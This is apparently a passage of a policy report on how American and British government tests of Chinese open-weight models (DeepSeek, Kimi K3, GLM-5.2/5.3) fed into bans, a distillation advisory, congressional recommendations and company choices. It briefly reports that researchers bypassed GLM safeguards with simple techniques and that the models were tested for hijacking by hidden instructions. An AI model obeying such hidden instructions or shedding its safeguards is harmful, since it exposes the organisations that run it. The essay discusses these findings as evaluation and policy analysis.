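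Moonshot, by comparison, released Kimi K3's weights on time, although UK AISI and CAISI had reported the model's weak safeguards four days earlier. That finding was more urgent than the one the other developer faced, which suggests that an official finding alone isn't enough to make a Chinese developer wait. Two cases are few, but they suggest that a developer's own view of its model matters more than an American agency's.

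The delay did not produce lasting safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports one new control that, on paper, continues after release: the licence requires a Z.ai security review of certain companies that host the model for customers, if their revenue exceeds a threshold. A large cloud company would probably comply, but a criminal with his own copy would ignore the requirement. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report is more critical of such licences in general, warning that some now make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and that models which are cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on.

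Z.ai advertised its models' ability to find flaws in other people's software but withheld most of the individual flaws. My Big Plunge reported that 53 of the 2,436 were public at the time of the announcement, and that the company was keeping most of the others under embargo while it notified the projects. UK AISI took a similar approach with Mythos Preview, publishing the scores without the exploits.

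### Companies kept choosing Chinese models

In the press release that carried Lutnick's warning against foreign AI, CAISI noted that DeepSeek had contributed to a rapid increase in the global use of Chinese models. Their use continued to grow. By March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Reuters' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* (2026) reported that models from Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax dominated worldwide usage rankings.

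American use grew too. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports from the House investigation that 60% of the token requests OpenRouter received from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure covers only OpenRouter's traffic. It omits companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes open-weight models look more popular than they are. It also omits companies that run Qwen on their own servers, and for this reason the committees thought that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Models that write longer answers also inflate any count of tokens.

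The committees asked three American companies why they used Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash has authorised several Chinese model families, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese open-weight models were competitive on all of these. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

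Cost mattered a great deal. The committees found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Prices per token can mislead, but by May 2026 CAISI's own comparison of cost per finished task also mostly favoured DeepSeek. A company reading the reports would therefore have found reasons to buy Chinese models as well as warnings against doing so.

DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks model files against cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints that change if the file is altered) and uses overlapping guardrails. Distrusting inputs and actions is the right defence against the hijacking that CAISI measured, although Uren points out that a company should take such care with any AI system. Yeni Şafak notes that the committees did not establish that the Chinese models had caused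 an attack or leak at any of the three.

Only Cursor reported plans to move away from Chinese open-weight models. It told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" the models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and develops the rival Grok models, so Cursor also had a commercial reason to switch. Neither reason is a test result from the reports, but the reports could have contributed indirectly if they made Washington more likely to restrict the models and Cursor expected that.

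These figures don't show whether adoption would have risen faster without the reports. Adoption did keep rising after Lutnick's warning, and when Congress asked, the companies talked about price and convenience.

### The order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and stop buying them. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the department made the order public on 19 October. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June, but MeriTalk and a law firm's note in The Legal 500, *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), both date it to July.

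The order came ten months after CAISI's first DeepSeek report, but most of the reported grounds for it concern things CAISI had not tested. According to MeriTalk, DHS objected that DeepSeek stores user data in China and sends prompts and answers to Chinese servers. It also cited security and privacy weaknesses that forensic analysts had found. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* adds that Mullin cited research on flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. These are risks of using the company's own service or app, whereas a copy of the weights on an American server can run without sending anything to DeepSeek.

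The order nonetheless covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems to include software that runs such a copy. The worry about Chinese servers hardly applies to that software, so Mullin needed other grounds for covering it. The DHS also claimed that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, as Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026) reported, and that they could produce biased or harmful content. CAISI's tests of hijacking and party narratives would have supported this part of the order much better than research on a phone app does. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which recommended the order, may have considered those tests, but the reported grounds don't include them.

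Several governments had restricted DeepSeek before CAISI published anything. TechRadar describes the earlier American bans, and the Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) describes the South Korean one, which officials justified by citing concerns about data collection and leaks.

| Date | Who acted | Restriction | CAISI's first report (30 September 2025) |
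|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US Defense Information Systems Agency | Banned DeepSeek | Not yet out |
| February 2025 | South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries | Blocked DeepSeek on their computers | Not yet out |
| March 2025 | US Commerce Department | Told staff not to use DeepSeek | Not yet out |
| Late 2025 | US Congress | Restricted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' systems | Already out |
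| 24 July 2026 | DHS | Removed DeepSeek from civilian agencies and barred purchases | Already out |

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, had banned its staff from using DeepSeek six months before CAISI reported on it. The evaluation gave later officials more evidence for an existing policy.

DeepSeek is also the only Chinese developer the order names. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were already public when Mullin signed it, so a ban based on the capability scores would have named Z.ai and Moonshot. The security results fit the order better, because CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack than the other Chinese models it had tested. But officials are at least as likely to have named DeepSeek because it was famous and already on other agencies' lists.

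According to The Legal 500, federal contractors with the relevant clause in their contracts must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or a subcontractor used a DeepSeek product, and report any they find within three business days. A renamed copy of the model would be hard to spot in such an inquiry.

### The September advisory on copying

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used proxies called "transfer stations" to hide where their requests came from, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among their developers.

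The advisory is about how Chinese companies trained their models, while CAISI tested how the finished models perform. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says the advisory refers to guidance from NIST, which is different from test results. CAISI's evaluations therefore seem to have had little influence on the advisory, if any.

Outsiders can also check much less of the advisory, since only the American companies hold the account records that would show who sent which requests. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. That list cannot be right as printed, because R1 came out in January 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models in the second half of that year. DeepSeek kept publishing updated versions under the same names,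 so the agencies may have merged several episodes into one. That would not undermine the general accusation, but it is a careless mistake in a document that names companies.

The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a free open-weight model from OpenAI, so copying its answers would not have required a proxy or a false account.

The agencies also published countermeasures. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes advice to vary answers, limit the depth of reasoning, or move suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. Chinese developers can also read this advice and look for signs that companies are following it, which makes it a little less useful. The agencies could have sent it privately to the few American companies that need it, but they presumably wanted the accusation to be public.

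Members of Congress were already proposing responses to the copying of AI models. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga drafted the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A Chinese developer could violate such a law even if its model did badly on every CAISI test.

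### How the House committees used CAISI's finding

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China opened a joint investigation on 29 April 2026, two days before CAISI published its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) linked the investigation to the spread of cheap Chinese models and to concern about distillation. The 2026 reports therefore did not start the investigation, but its conclusions included one of their findings.

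In the foreword to the report of 20 November, the chairmen cited NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, along with an American developer's comparison of the model with Mythos Preview. They concluded from these that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. This is the clearest public case of a CAISI evaluation of a Chinese model being used in a policy argument.

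The NIST finding supports only part of that conclusion. It ranks GLM-5.3 against other open-weight models but doesn't measure its distance from the American models. CAISI's separate estimate of a gap of about four months fits the chairmen's claim. However, the comparison with Mythos Preview came from a competitor of Z.ai, and in Irregular's tests GLM-5.3 was far behind on attacks across a network.

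The bigger problem is with the report's recommendations to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and keep federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. A ban may protect an agency from a model that leaks its data or obeys a hidden instruction, but it does not stop a criminal from using GLM-5.3 against the agency, which is the danger CAISI's cyber finding describes. Other recommendations address that danger better, such as a dedicated channel for intelligence on AI threats, coordinated reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and an independent board to investigate serious ones.

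Uren's preferred proposal is a national effort to build American open-weight models with public computing power and lawful access to the leading American models for training. He argues that holding Chinese developers back has not worked as hoped and that companies will keep using Chinese models until they have a good alternative. The effort would reduce dependence on China, but it would also release another strong model that could not be recalled and that attackers could use regardless of its origin.

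The committees also found that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, which gave them a reason to discount reassuring tests. Uren calls the report "a bit handwavy" about the risks here, since the same could be true of any AI system. If the committees are right, CAISI's tests can reveal problems in a model but can never show that it is safe, and GLM-5.2's good result against public hijacking attacks is only weak evidence of its safety.

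The classified annex may contain better evidence. The report's contents page gives titles for the two public annexes, one on Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force and the other on state support for AI developers, but lists the third only as classified. This falls well short of Canada's guidance on describing withheld material, since readers cannot tell which question the withheld pages address. Congress had not enacted any of the 12 recommendations when Yeni Şafak reported on them.

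The tests were also part of the wider debate about restrictions. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a CNAS article in Just Security, attributed the renewed debate in August to the release of Kimi K3 and listed the model's "lack of guardrails" among what alarmed national security officials. UK AISI and CAISI had reported the weak safeguards three weeks earlier, so their assessment may have shaped that view. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the other side, saying that excellent open-source models "should be used".

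### China and other governments

China has its own reasons to change its policy on open weights. On 8 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that researchers expected Beijing to weigh the security risks of open releases against a strategy that had served it well (Shen, 2026). Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego said that China might, like the United States, conclude that models as strong as Mythos are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". CAISI had not yet published its GLM-5.2 assessment, so the worry came from the models themselves and from Anthropic's handling of Mythos.

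According to the House report, the State Council has told officials to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but Beijing has also reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a limit would leave attackers abroad with fewer strong models to download. CAISI would also have fewer to download and would have to test through a hosted service, which the developer can filter or close.

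No Chinese agency in this record published tests like CAISI's. The intelligence chief Chen Yixin warned about Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in September but gave no test results. The state research body CAICT tested Chinese companies' models. The comparisons between Chinese and American models came from companies. Z.ai published its own scores beside those of Mythos 5, and the security firm 360 claimed in June that its Tulongfeng system had matched Mythos at discovering vulnerabilities. According to CNA, nobody had independently verified either company's claims. The strongest American models are closed, so a Chinese government tester could not download their weights, as CAISI can with open-weight Chinese models.

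South Korea's ban of February 2025 was about an online service and the data it collects. Japan's AI Safety Institute did work much closer to CAISI's when it measured GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. Governments that examine a Chinese app and governments that test a Chinese model can reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. A bank that runs the weights on its own machines avoids most of the data collection problem, but it still has to consider the model's ability to write attack code, because its attackers can run the same weights.

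### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The advisory on copying and CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.3 came out the same month and evidently did not prevent the agreement. The agreement isn't evidence that the reports helped, since both governments had many other reasons to want a channel after a summer of AI security incidents.

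American restrictions continued despite the dialogue. The DHS published its DeepSeek order in October, and Beijing responded with another complaint about the politicisation of technology. In November, the House committees asked for much broader bans.

An incident channel could still be useful to the testers as a proper place to send private warnings. They could say that a model about to become downloadable helps with exploit work, without including the attack that proves it. Kimi K3 would have been a good first use, but the channel came two months too late.
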